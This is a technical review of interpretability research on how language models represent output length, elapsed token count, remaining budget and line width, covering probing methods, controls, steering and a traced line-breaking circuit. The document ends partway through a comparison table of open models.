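# How language models represent output length and remaining budget while generating text

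## What a model would have to track, and how researchers look for it

A large language model writes text one token at a time, and a token is often a word or part of a word. The standard design has no built-in counter for how many tokens the model has written or how many it may still write. Yet people routinely ask for a 100-word summary or a two-paragraph reply, and the software around the model usually limits the output length as well. For about a decade, researchers have looked inside text-generating neural networks for signs that they track length, and have found many. How much these signs explain depends on which length a study measured and how it tried to rule out simpler explanations.

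### How a response ends

Almost all current models are transformers. The model turns each token into a vector of numbers, and a stack of layers, often a few dozen, then revises that vector. Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, write out one layer in two steps, which in simplified form are:

a = x + Attention(x)
output = a + FeedForward(a)

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward network then works on each position alone. Each adds its result to the existing vector, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The vector at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

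One entry in that vocabulary is the end-of-sequence token, whose emission ends the response. At each position, as Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, describe it, the model chooses between a content token and this special one. No separate module sets the length. If p(t) is the probability of the end-of-sequence token at step t along a given text, the chance of stopping at exactly step n is

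p(n) × (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n−1))

Suppose the probability p of ending the response were 1% at every step. Responses would average 100 tokens, but about 40% of them would end within the first 50 and 13% would run past 200. For responses to have sensible lengths, p has to stay near zero until the right moment and then rise sharply, so something in the hidden state must mark that moment.

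The signal to stop need not be a count, since a response can also end because its content is complete. Newman and colleagues found both kinds of signal in small recurrent networks trained on strings of nested brackets. A simple classifier could predict from the hidden states whether a string was allowed to end, even in networks trained without an end-of-sequence token. Networks trained with the token also sorted their hidden states by position in the string, much more than the others did. This sorting seems to have hurt them on strings ten times longer than any in training, where they scored 0.60 to 0.68 on a bracket-closing measure, compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for networks trained without the token. The difference was less consistent in translation from German, so the bracket result is only suggestive for ordinary language.

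*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) traces part of the high probability that translation systems give to an empty translation to their use of the same token to end sentences of every length. That token is very frequent, which raises its probability even at length zero.

### Five quantities in one request

In this example, a user pastes in an article and asks for a 100-word summary. The prompt is 900 tokens long, and the software cuts off any response at 400 tokens. Each word takes 1.3 tokens on average, and the finished summary will be 120 words long. After the first 40 words, the numbers are as follows.

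| Quantity | Meaning | Value after 40 words |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed count (t) | How much of the response the model has written | 52 tokens |
| Total length (T) | How long the finished response turns out to be | 156 tokens |
| Remaining length (T − t) | How much the model will in fact still write | 104 tokens |
| Target | The length that the prompt asks for | 100 words, about 130 tokens |
| Remaining budget | The part of the allowance still unspent | 348 tokens |

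Suppose a model is writing a summary and the target length leaves room for 60 more words, but the model will write 80. A hidden state could accurately encode the 80 and the summary would still be too long, because that estimate predicts how much the model will write, not how much the user asked for.

Remaining length is how much more text the model will generate, while remaining budget is how much more it is allowed to generate. The budget may come from an instruction, a software limit like the one in this example, or the context window, which is the maximum amount of text, input and output together, that the model can handle at once. With a window of 8,192 tokens, the example would have 7,240 left, so the model would reach the 400-token limit first.

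Remaining length and remaining budget can differ in real experiments. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) capped responses at 1,024 tokens to save computing time and did not mention the limit in the prompts. A response at token 1,000 therefore had a remaining budget of 24, regardless of what the model was about to write. T can't be observed for a response that was cut short, so the team discarded those responses. They made up under half a percent of the test responses from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but 31% on a set of long reasoning problems. Results about remaining length on that second set describe only the responses that ended by themselves.

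The total length, T, does not exist until the response ends, whereas the elapsed count covers tokens already generated and any target length is in the prompt. When the software picks tokens with some randomness, the same prompt can yield a different T on each run, so even the best prediction from the prompt could give only a typical value.

### Position codes and the causal mask

The obvious raw material for an elapsed count is a token's position. Attention on its own is indifferent to order, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, so designers add position codes. GPT-3 learned one vector for each absolute position and added it to the token's own vector. Most recent open models use rotary codes instead. These rotate the query and key, the two vectors whose inner product sets how strongly one token attends to another, by angles that grow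 with position. If R(m) is the rotation at position m, then

(R(m)q) · (R(n)k) = q · (R(n − m)k)

and only the distance between the two tokens survives. On paper, a model with rotary codes can register that two tokens are 50 apart but not that one of them is the 950th.

In practice, a language model can learn position without position codes because of the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models without these codes. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for a model with learned codes, and its middle layers encoded absolute position about as accurately. A model trained to fill in blanks, which has no causal mask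 and sees text on both sides, did far worse without codes, reaching a perplexity of 147 compared with about 4 with them.

Haviv and colleagues conjecture that the mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. An attention head could do this by spreading its attention evenly, which gives each visible token a weight of 1/i at position i. The weight on the first token halves between positions 10 and 20, but between positions 1,000 and 1,001 it changes by only a millionth. Nearby positions are therefore harder to distinguish later in the sequence, and the position estimates that Haviv and colleagues recovered did become less precise along the sequence.

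Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Behind RoPE* that the mask creates position-dependent attention even in a transformer with no learned parameters. They also observed it distorting the purely relative pattern of rotary codes in Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) distinguishes two routes by which absolute position enters attention scores, the mask and the residual stream. The residual stream carries position-dependent information partly derived from the first token of the text. Averaged over heads, the effect was largest in the first five tokens and small beyond the first 25. This measurement covers only attention scores, so hidden states may still carry position information later in the text.

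Even an exact position would be the wrong number for most purposes. In the summary example, the 52nd token of the response is at position 952, so the model would have to account for where the response began. Subtracting the prompt length would still give a count of tokens rather than words. In one response that Merzouk and colleagues print token by token, "25" and "can't" take two tokens each, and a formatting mark takes one even though it isn't a word. A 100-word target requires a separate count of word boundaries, and transformers have difficulty counting exactly in any unit. If every prompt in a study had the same length, position and the number of response tokens so far would increase together, and no measurement could separate them.

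### Probes, error measures and controls

To find out whether hidden states carry a quantity, researchers train a probe: a small predictor that reads the quantity from frozen hidden states. They run the model over many texts, store the hidden states, label each with the true value, and fit the probe to one part of the data before testing it on another. The model itself does not change. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum,

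estimate = w · h + b

where h is the hidden state and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. Merzouk and colleagues use this form for remaining length. Moon and colleagues use a nonlinear probe, a two-layer network with 100 units in the middle, for the elapsed count. The nonlinear version can pick up information stored in a more tangled form, but it may also do part of the work itself, so its success says less about how directly the model represents the quantity.

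The two teams also report different scores. Mean absolute error is the average size of a miss, ignoring its sign, in tokens. R-squared compares the squared misses with those of a predictor that always answers with the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. Because R² depends on how widely the true values vary, it does not by itself give the size of the error in tokens. A typical (root-mean-square) error of 10 tokens gives an R² of 0.99 when lengths have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, but 0.56 when the standard deviation is 15.

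Mean absolute error has the opposite weakness. For Llama-3.1-8B, Merzouk and colleagues report that a predictor which always answers with the median remaining length is off by an average of 61 tokens on a trivia set and 188 on the long reasoning problems. A probe with an error of 60 tokens would barely improve on that predictor for trivia but would be far more accurate for reasoning. Probes therefore need to be compared with baselines, at minimum a constant guess. A stricter baseline for remaining length is a countdown, which estimates total length once, at the end of the prompt, and subtracts one for each token generated. Only a probe that beats the countdown shows that hidden states during the response add information beyond that initial estimate.

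A probe may also score well by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing for this with control tasks, in which the probe trains on random labels that it can learn only by memorising. They call the gap between the real score and the control score selectivity, and on part-of-speech tagging they found linear probes more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy. Merzouk and colleagues adapted the test to length by shuffling the labels in two ways on GSM8K:

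| Predictor of remaining length (Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K) | Mean absolute error, tokens |
|---|---|
| Constant median | 70.2 |
| Probe trained on labels shuffled across responses | 66.5 |
| Probe trained on labels shuffled within each response | 67.6 |
| Probe trained on true labels | 34.5 |

Shuffling the remaining-token counts within each response is the more informative control. It changes only their order, so a probe can still learn that some responses are long. Learning this reduced the probe's error by less than three tokens, so nearly all of the real probe's advantage came from tracking the position within the response.

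Researchers can also apply the probe to a randomised, untrained copy of the model. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes recovered a significant amount of information even from random features. This check matters more than usual for length because Kim and colleagues found position-dependent patterns in a transformer with no learned parameters, so some of the count may come from the architecture rather than from training. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a negative result with a linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network. The information may be in another layer or encoded nonlinearly.

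### Three grades of evidence

If a probe passes all these tests, the quantity can be decoded, which is the weakest of three claims a study might make. A stronger claim is that changing the quantity inside the model changes what the model writes. The strongest is that the unaltered model relies on the quantity during ordinary generation.

Even if a probe can recover a property from a model's hidden states, the model may not use that property, because the probe is trained separately and for a different purpose. In work that Belinkov reviews, Ravichander and colleagues trained models on data in which a property was useless for the task, and probes could still recover it. Similarly, a hidden state may contain the number of tokens generated so far as a by-product of position encodings, without any later layer using it.

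Researchers use steering to test for causal effects. They alter hidden states during generation, usually by adding a vector v scaled by a strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. The vector can be the weights of a linear probe or the difference between the average hidden states of two kinds of text. If adding it reliably lengthens responses, the direction causally influences length. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept steering as evidence of causal influence but warn against treating it as an explanation of the mechanism. The added vector may disturb several features at once, or produce the result through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

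To show that a model relies on a signal, researchers have to interfere with the signal already there. They remove it, or replace it with the signal from another run, and check whether the behaviour breaks. For remaining length, that would mean an end-of-sequence token arriving too early or too late. Merzouk and colleagues have both decoding and steering results, but under the heading "Usability is not use" they say that this further test is still missing. The test matters because Elazar and colleagues, also discussed in Belinkov's review, found that erasing a grammatical property from hidden states could do little harm to a model's predictions, even when probes read that property easily.

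A removal experiment that finds no effect is not conclusive either, since models often store the same information in several places. Ruscio and colleagues deleted the direction in the residual stream that best predicted absolute position, and the trace of position in attention scores fell by only 3%. Switching off 52 randomly chosen attention heads reduced it by 17%.

### Early work on recurrent networks

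Researchers began looking for length signals before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues recall that around 2015, researchers inspecting the neurons of recurrent networks one by one found some that tracked brackets, quotations and the length of a line. Recurrent networks are well suited to counting because they read text in order and carry forward a single state, which they update at each token.

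Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016) looked for a length counter in recurrent translation networks, which read a source sentence and then write its translation. According to Newman and colleagues, the hidden states behaved like a counter that goes up while the network reads and down while it writes. The countdown resembles a remaining length more than an elapsed count. The signal was spread over several units, so inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed it. Predicting length from many units at once worked better, and Moon and colleagues later applied that regression approach to modern language models. The counter itself does not carry over to transformers, because they have no single running state to decrement. At each new token, a transformer has to work out again how far along it is, using the information that attention collects.

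## How much has been written so far

The most direct evidence that a transformer's hidden states carry a count of the tokens generated so far comes from short summaries. Moon and colleagues had open models shorten single sentences, stored the models' internal vectors at every generated token, and trained probes to predict each token's position in the summary from its vectors. The best probes were nearly perfect, but several other quantities change along with the count in this set-up, so it is harder to tell which of them the probes detected.

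### Predicting the step number

The sentences came from a Google dataset that pairs each one with a shortened version. In the test set, the shortened versions are on average 45% as long as the originals. The team used three prompts that give different amounts of information about length.

| Prompt | Length information |
|---|---|
| No-constraint | None |
| Length | How many tokens to delete |
| Priming | How many tokens the source has, how many to keep and how many to delete |

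The numbers came from the reference summaries, and the models always picked the most probable next token.

The team took four vectors from each layer: the attention output, the sum of that output and the incoming vector, the feed-forward network's output, and the layer's final sum. They fed the two-layer probe one of these at a time. For Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, the R² scores across the three prompts were as follows.

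| Vector | First layer | Second layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.94–0.98 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.88–0.95 |
| Incoming vector plus attention output | 0.00–0.11 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.89–0.94 |
| Feed-forward output | 0.84–0.89 | 0.70–0.77 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Final sum | 0.90–0.95 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.85–0.92 |

The second layer's attention output was also the best or nearly the best source in larger Llama models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5. With the models' weights compressed to 4 bits, as in the table, it scored at least 0.94 in every case except Phi-3.5-mini with the Priming prompt, where it scored 0.73. Scores for attention output fell in the later layers and partly recovered in the last one. Using 8-bit or uncompressed weights usually changed the scores little, but with the Priming prompt, the second-layer score of Llama-3-8B fell from 0.98 at 4 bits to 0.91 at 8 bits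 and 0.85 without compression.

The near-zero scores in the first layer are odd compared with the others. Moon and colleagues conclude that the initial token vectors contain little length information, which is surely right, but the sum also includes an attention output that scores at least 0.94 by itself. The feed-forward network receives only this sum, and the probe could predict the step from the network's output with an R² of at least 0.84, so the sum must contain the information. Most likely the token's own vector dominates the sum, and the small probe could not separate the length information from it. A low R² in this table can therefore mean that the probe failed to find the count even though it was present.

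### Single units

No single unit in the vector works as a counter. Moon and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of the 5,120 units in the second-layer attention output of Llama-2-13B, for both the original model and a version fine-tuned on the summarisation data.

| Model and prompt | Three best units (R²) | Average R² of the best 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, No-constraint | 2,100 (0.11), 110 (0.10), 435 (0.09) | 0.06 |
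| Original, Length | 2,100 (0.14), 110 (0.10), 435 (0.06) | 0.05 |
| Original, Priming | 371 (0.38), 2,741 (0.32), 1,380 (0.23) | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned, No-constraint | 2,741 (0.42), 1,380 (0.35), 371 (0.34) | 0.19 |
| Fine-tuned, Length | 1,380 (0.39), 371 (0.38), 2,741 (0.37) | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned, Priming | 371 (0.40), 2,741 (0.39), 1,380 (0.34) | 0.21 |

An R² of 0.38 reduces the typical error by only 21% compared with always guessing the average, while an R² of 0.99 reduces it by 90%. The full vector predicts the step so well because many weak signals add up, much as they did in the recurrent translation networks of 2016.

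The three units that best predicted the step stayed the same when the prompt also gave the number of tokens to delete. With the Priming prompt, a different set of units came out on top and predicted the step better. After fine-tuning, those same three units were the best predictors with every prompt, even the one with no length information. Moon and colleagues describe these units as more active, although the table measures how well each unit predicts the step, not how large its values are. They also take the overlap as a sign that a detailed prompt works like a form of fine-tuning. Sharing three units out of 5,120 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but the Priming prompt is also longer and worded differently, so its length figures may not be the reason these units ranked highest.

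For the full vector, fine-tuning raised Llama-2-13B's second-layer scores from 0.96 with the No-constraint prompt and 0.94 with the Length prompt to 0.99 with both. The scores for the last layer's attention output fell slightly, from 0.91–0.93 to 0.87–0.90. In a separate experiment, multiplying the best units by a constant changed the length of the summaries, which is causal evidence that probes cannot provide.

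### How attention could produce a count

A position signal can arise before any training. In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) fed random vectors into a newly initialised transformer without position codes. A probe could still estimate each vector's place in a sequence of 512, and its estimates were more accurate with more layers.

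The cause is averaging. A new model's weights are small, so its attention scores are all close to zero and each of the m visible tokens gets a weight of about 1/m. The attention output is then roughly the mean of m unrelated vectors, and a mean varies less the more items go into it. For vectors of width d and initial weights with standard deviation σ, Chi and colleagues derive

variance at position m = d²σ⁴ / m

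With a hidden size of 768 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the variance falls from about 0.094 at position 1 to 0.0094 at position 10 and 0.00094 at position 100. After such a model was trained on web text, its lowest layer still followed this pattern closely, but higher layers departed from it.

Training could also find weights that compute position exactly. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that a single layer is enough, using one attention head and the special token that starts every text:

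1. Every token's vector has a 1 in its first slot. Only the start token also has a 1 in its second slot.
2. The head computes its keys from the first slot, so all keys are identical and each of the t visible tokens gets a weight of exactly 1/t.
3. The head copies the second slot. Only the start token contributes, and the output is 1/t.
4. The feed-forward network converts 1/t into t.

The proof shows that such weights exist but doesn't establish that training produces them. When Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models without position encodings, the attention patterns were most similar to those of models with relative encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens, and least similar to those of models with absolute or rotary encodings.

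To track how much it has written, a model needs an anchor token at the start of the response rather than the start of the text. Kazemnejad and colleagues remark that an instruction can take the place of the start token. Suppose an attention head ignored every prompt token except the last and spread its attention evenly over that token and the response. After 52 response tokens, the last prompt token would get 1/53 of the attention, and the next response token would lower that share by about 0.00035. If the head instead spread its attention evenly over the whole text, including a 900-token prompt, the first token's share would be 1/952 and would fall by only about a millionth. Anchoring at the start of the response makes the change more than 300 times as large, but the head has to tell response tokens from prompt tokens, which probably takes an earlier layer.

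Another possible route is for attention to measure the distance from an earlier token. If each vector already contains its position, a query of (1, −t) and a key of (i, 1) have the inner product i − t, so attention can subtract one position from another. Rotary codes make distance available without this step. A head that attends to the last prompt token could then respond more weakly as the response gets longer. The summarisation prompts all end with the same words, "would be:", which could serve as a convenient anchor. Moon and colleagues did not trace which heads produce the signal they found, so both routes are only candidates for Llama-2.

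### Where position shows up in the network

Besides shrinking the variance, averaging leaves a trace of position in the directions of the vectors. Neighbouring positions have similar vectors because they average almost the same tokens. If the weights are equal and the token vectors are unrelated, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) between position i and a later position j is √(i/j). It is 0.95 for positions 10 and 11, and 0.71 for positions 10 and 20.

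Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, measured how often closer positions had more similar vectors. In small transformers trained to reverse strings of digits, the share was 58% in the raw token vectors, 91% after one layer and 98% after two, then fell to 83% by the sixth. Models trained on three other tasks showed a similar pattern. Variance indicated position less reliably in these trained models, and in one printed example the order was reversed in the last layer. The early peak and later decline resemble the layer pattern in the summarisation probes, although these models had six layers, about ten million parameters and no positional encodings.

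Other work places the signal somewhat later. Haviv and colleagues found no position information at the input of their 1.3-billion-parameter model without position codes, a clear signal within four layers, and a marked loss in the final layers of every model they probed. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) reports that only the first few tokens have distinct position components after one layer, and that later tokens acquire theirs over several more. This finding need not contradict the high first-layer scores from summarisation, because it rests on plots of the directions with the most variation, which can hide small differences that a trained probe can detect.

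Haviv and colleagues also tested whether their model used what it had learned about position. Shuffling the preceding tokens raised the prediction loss from about 4 to about 11. The model clearly depends on word order, but it could do so without keeping an absolute count of tokens, and shuffled text is harder to continue for many reasons.

### Position in the text or count of the output

A token's position in the text is the prompt length plus the number of tokens generated so far, so a probe that seems to decode that number may be decoding position instead. Moon and colleagues did not vary prompt length independently of output length, but their source sentences differ in length, which rules out the simplest version of this objection.

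The examples they print have source sentences of 14, 22 and 35 words. The Priming prompt adds 21 words, so the summary begins at word 36, 44 or 57 of the text. Word 57 is the first word of the summary when the source has 35 words, but the sixth when it has 30 and the ninth when it has 27. A probe that knew only the position could not choose between them. If prompt length P and step t varied independently, the best R² that a linear probe could get from position alone would be

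R² = Var(t) / (Var(t) + Var(P))

Such a probe could reach 0.99 only if prompt lengths varied no more than a tenth as much as step numbers. Longer sentences tend to get longer summaries, which would help somewhat, but not nearly enough.

The probe could still be calculating the number of tokens written by subtracting the prompt length from the position, if the hidden state contains both, and the Priming prompt even includes the source length as a number. The high R² would then be genuine, but the model would have no output counter. Raw position is a less likely input to the probe, though still a possible one, because the trace of it that Ruscio and colleagues found in the attention scores of rotary models is already weak by tokens 25 to 50, roughly where these summaries start. Distance from the end of the prompt seems a more plausible source of the count.

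The team's data split may also make the probes look more accurate than they are. They trained on a random 90% of the data and tested on the rest, and they don't mention keeping all the tokens of a summary together. If step 5 of a summary is in the test data while steps 4 and 6 are in the training data, a probe can recognise the sentence and interpolate between those two steps. They also report no baseline that uses position and prompt length, and no probe on an untrained copy of the model, which would matter given what Chi and colleagues found.

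A direct test of whether a model counts from the start of its response would put irrelevant text of random length before the same request. If the model does count this way, a probe trained with short prompts should still work with long ones. No published study appears to have run this test for the number of tokens written so far. Merzouk and colleagues used prompt length as a baseline, but for predicting total length. It lowered the average error from 58.7 to 52.4 tokens, while their probe lowered it to 42.3.

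The closest evidence for a count that starts partway through a text comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026), which examined three attention heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-70B on texts containing three random character strings of equal length. For two of the heads, the query a given number of characters into the third string matched best with the key of a string of exactly that length. So the query reflects how far the model is into the current string. Longer strings also made the third one start later, by up to 88 characters, and a signal tied to the start of the text would have shifted with it. This doesn't replace the missing test, because the start moved in step with the string length and the strings had at most 49 characters. It does show that a large model can restart its count within a text.

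### Short summaries, and tokens as a stand-in for words

Most of the summaries that Moon and colleagues print are under ten words long. If step numbers were spread evenly from 1 to 20, an R² of 0.99 would correspond to a typical error of about 0.6 tokens, and 0.95 to about 1.3. If they were spread evenly over 500 tokens, an R² of 0.99 would correspond to an error of about 14. There is little reason to expect an R² that high over 500 tokens, since both 1/t and the similarity between neighbours change more and more slowly as t grows. The team also tried translation and one-sentence story endings, but only to test the scaling of units, and those outputs are short too.

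Short outputs also make it hard to distinguish the number of tokens written from the number remaining. If every summary were ten tokens long, there would always be seven tokens left after the third, and a probe trained to predict one quantity would do equally well on the other. Real summaries vary in length, but a prompt that fixes the length makes it easier to calculate one quantity from the other. Testing the same probe on responses of 50 and 500 tokens would help distinguish them, because token 40 is near the end of the shorter response but near the start of the longer one.

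Most users give lengths in words, but the probes predicted tokens, which can be roughly converted to words. Suppose words average 1.3 tokens with a standard deviation of 0.7, and that their lengths are independent. A 100-word text then takes 130 tokens, give or take 7, so a perfect token count would put the word count within about 5. For a ten-word summary, the error would be about 1.7 words, which is proportionally much larger. Recurring long names or technical terms would add an error that does not average out. In an extreme case, one model whose units the team had scaled produced "AssBlewUpNatGasPipEgy.", a single word made of many tokens.

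A model might instead track words directly. The summarisation data can't show whether it does, because token and word counts rise almost together in short English sentences. Dunefsky and colleagues found a hint that models can relate different units. The keys for a target such as "10-word" resembled those for character strings of a certain length, and the matching lengths lay close to a straight line, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97 across the pairs of units they compared. But this result concerns how the model stores a target length, not how it tracks the amount written so far. Testing whether the running count is in tokens, words or something in between would require texts in which the number of tokens per word varies widely, with separate probes for each unit.

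## Room left on a line: a mechanism traced in detail

Emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width, and a model continuing such a text has to predict a newline whenever the next word would not fit. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, computes this prediction from the lengths of single tokens, and they tested the main steps by altering them. The central signal is the remaining budget, which is the number of characters the line can still hold.

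### A limit the text never states

In one prompt, the lines wrap at 50 characters. The first two have 49 and 47 characters, and the third has 42 so far and reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". The natural next word is "aluminum", but with its space it would bring the line to 51 characters, so a newline should come first. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79. In a second version the atomic number is 50, so the next word is "tin". That brings the line to 46 characters, and the model writes the word.

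The prompt doesn't state the limit of 50, and each finished line only sets bounds on it. The first line has 49 characters, and its next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the limit is between 49 and 52. The second line gives looser bounds, 47 and 54. The limit could therefore be 51 or 52, and "aluminum" might fit. But a model that takes the length of recent lines as the width would still break the line here. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Haiku combines several earlier lines. It may use the longest one or a weighted average of the most recent.

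To test this systematically, the researchers removed all newlines from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line.

### Adding up the characters

A token reaches the model as an arbitrary number that doesn't show how many characters it has. The model learns these lengths in training, and the initial token vectors already contain them. Attention heads in the first two layers turn them into a count for the line, with the previous newline as the anchor. Each head works roughly as follows:

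1. For the first few tokens of a line, the head attends almost entirely to the previous newline.
2. After that, it spreads its attention over the most recent tokens.
3. Its output gives a rough character count, based on the number of tokens and an average length of about four characters.
4. If the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average, the output shifts up or down.

One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens, then switches to the previous four to eight tokens. It gives only a crude estimate by itself, but other heads switch at different points. The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97. Gurnee and colleagues found that attention outputs affected the count four times as much as the feed-forward networks did.

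Suppose the unfinished line about element 13 has nine tokens. At an average of 4.5 characters each, the first estimate would be about 40 characters. Words such as "element" and "atomic" are longer than average, so the correction would raise the estimate towards the true count of 42.

### Why the count lies on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer-2 hidden states for each character count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six directions capture 95% of their variation, and in the first three the curve looks like a helix. A linear probe on the hidden states after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model doesn't store it as a single number that grows along one direction.

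The team also used a separately trained network to break the hidden states down into sparse features, which are directions that are each active on only a few tokens. Ten of these features track the count. At the word "called", for example, two were active, one for counts of about 35 to 55 and the other for about 45 to 65. The features mark positions along the curve, and the relative strength of two neighbours gives the position between them. The ranges get wider at higher counts, so the estimate is coarser towards the end of a long line.

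A set of 150 classifiers, one for each possible character count, had a typical error of five characters after layer 1. That error is large when "aluminum" misses the limit by one character, but the representation becomes more precise over the next two layers.

The curve makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two tokens through an inner product. If the count c and the width w were each a single number, that product would be c × w, which keeps growing with c and has no peak where the two match. If both are angles on a circle that takes P characters to go round, the inner product is

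cos(2π(c − w) / P)

which is largest when c equals w. Rotating one of them by d characters gives

cos(2π(c + d − w) / P)

which is largest when exactly d characters remain. Rotary position codes use the same algebra, but there the angle depends on a token's position, while here it depends on a quantity that the model has computed.

A single circle would give too broad a peak. With P = 155, the score five characters from the peak is still 0.98. Averaging in two more circles that turn two and three times as fast lowers it to 0.91, so the extra dimensions sharpen the peak. Haiku's curve isn't made of exact circles, but Gurnee and colleagues found that circular components like these explain at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible directions.

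### Heads that respond near the edge

Haiku stores the width on the newline tokens, which have their own features for the length of the line they end. When an attention head compares the current token with an earlier newline, the query contains the count so far and the key contains the width. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width are weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate these directions so that each count aligns with a slightly larger width, with a similarity close to 1. These boundary heads therefore attend to the newline when the line is almost full. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

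The first of the three boundary heads that the team examined produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so its output alone is ambiguous. The other two have different offsets, so their outputs change most over different ranges of remaining characters.

| Boundary head | Characters remaining where its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
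| Head 2 | 5–15 |

The three outputs sum to an evenly spaced curve that separates all the values in this range. Two directions capture 92% of the curve's variation. The character count needs more directions, probably because its range is much larger. When 42 of 50 characters have been used, eight remain, and heads 0 and 2 should contribute most to distinguishing eight from seven or nine.

### Does the next word fit?

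The boundary signal appears about a third of the way through the model and doesn't depend on the next word. Later layers combine it with that word's length. Gurnee and colleagues found that, about 90% of the way through, the model represents the characters remaining and the length of the next token in nearly perpendicular directions. A weighted sum can then subtract one from the other, and the model should break the line if the word is longer than the space left.

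| | "aluminum" | "tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Line width | 50 | 50 |
| Characters so far | 42 | 42 |
| Characters remaining | 8 | 8 |
| Next word, with its space | 9 | 4 |
| Space left over | −1 | 4 |
| Prediction | Newline | The word |

The team derived a linear boundary from the averages and used it to classify positions in real text. It ranked a position where a newline belonged above one where it didn't 91% of the time. Some errors come from the classifier, which used only three dimensions, and some from the model's predictions of the next word.

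Haiku seems to check only whether the most likely next word fits. A more thorough method would move the probability of every word that is too long to the newline. The probabilities did not follow that pattern when the team compared predictions at the ends of lines with predictions for the same text without newlines. The team also did not determine how the model handles words of several tokens, where the length of the next token is not enough to tell whether the whole word fits.

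### Altering the count and confusing it

To test whether Haiku uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues removed the main directions representing it from the hidden states in one early layer. Predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but changed little elsewhere. Removing the directions for characters remaining had the same effect. Removing directions can also destroy unrelated information that shares them, but that damage should have affected predictions of other tokens too.

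They also replaced the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. If μ(c) is the average hidden state at count c, the new state is

h − μ(42) + μ(c)

Changing only the six count directions, in three neighbouring layers and at the last two tokens, was enough to change whether the model inserted a line break. The model also responded to changes in the characters-remaining signal. The line count meets the strictest of the three standards of evidence, because removing it from the unaltered model disrupts the behaviour it is supposed to control.

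Some inputs disrupt the count without any direct edit to the hidden states. In records of changes to source code, the string "@@" marks a place where a new count might sensibly begin. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" there instead. When the team inserted this string into the "aluminum" prompt while keeping the line lengths the same, the newline prediction broke down, and the same heads divided their attention between the newline and the inserted string.

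To find out whether any odd insertion would do this, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and a newline usually remained the top prediction. The few that lowered it sharply, including ">>", "}}" and "||", mostly looked like code or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to lower it more. The effect also appeared when the prompt asked the model to compare the lengths of two lines. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers found the weakness by studying the heads and only then tested it.

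### What open models share with Haiku

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, so several groups have looked for the same mechanism in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers the widest range of models. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted a newline where one belonged, and trained linear probes to predict the character count.

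| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% across sizes | 0.49 | 18 |

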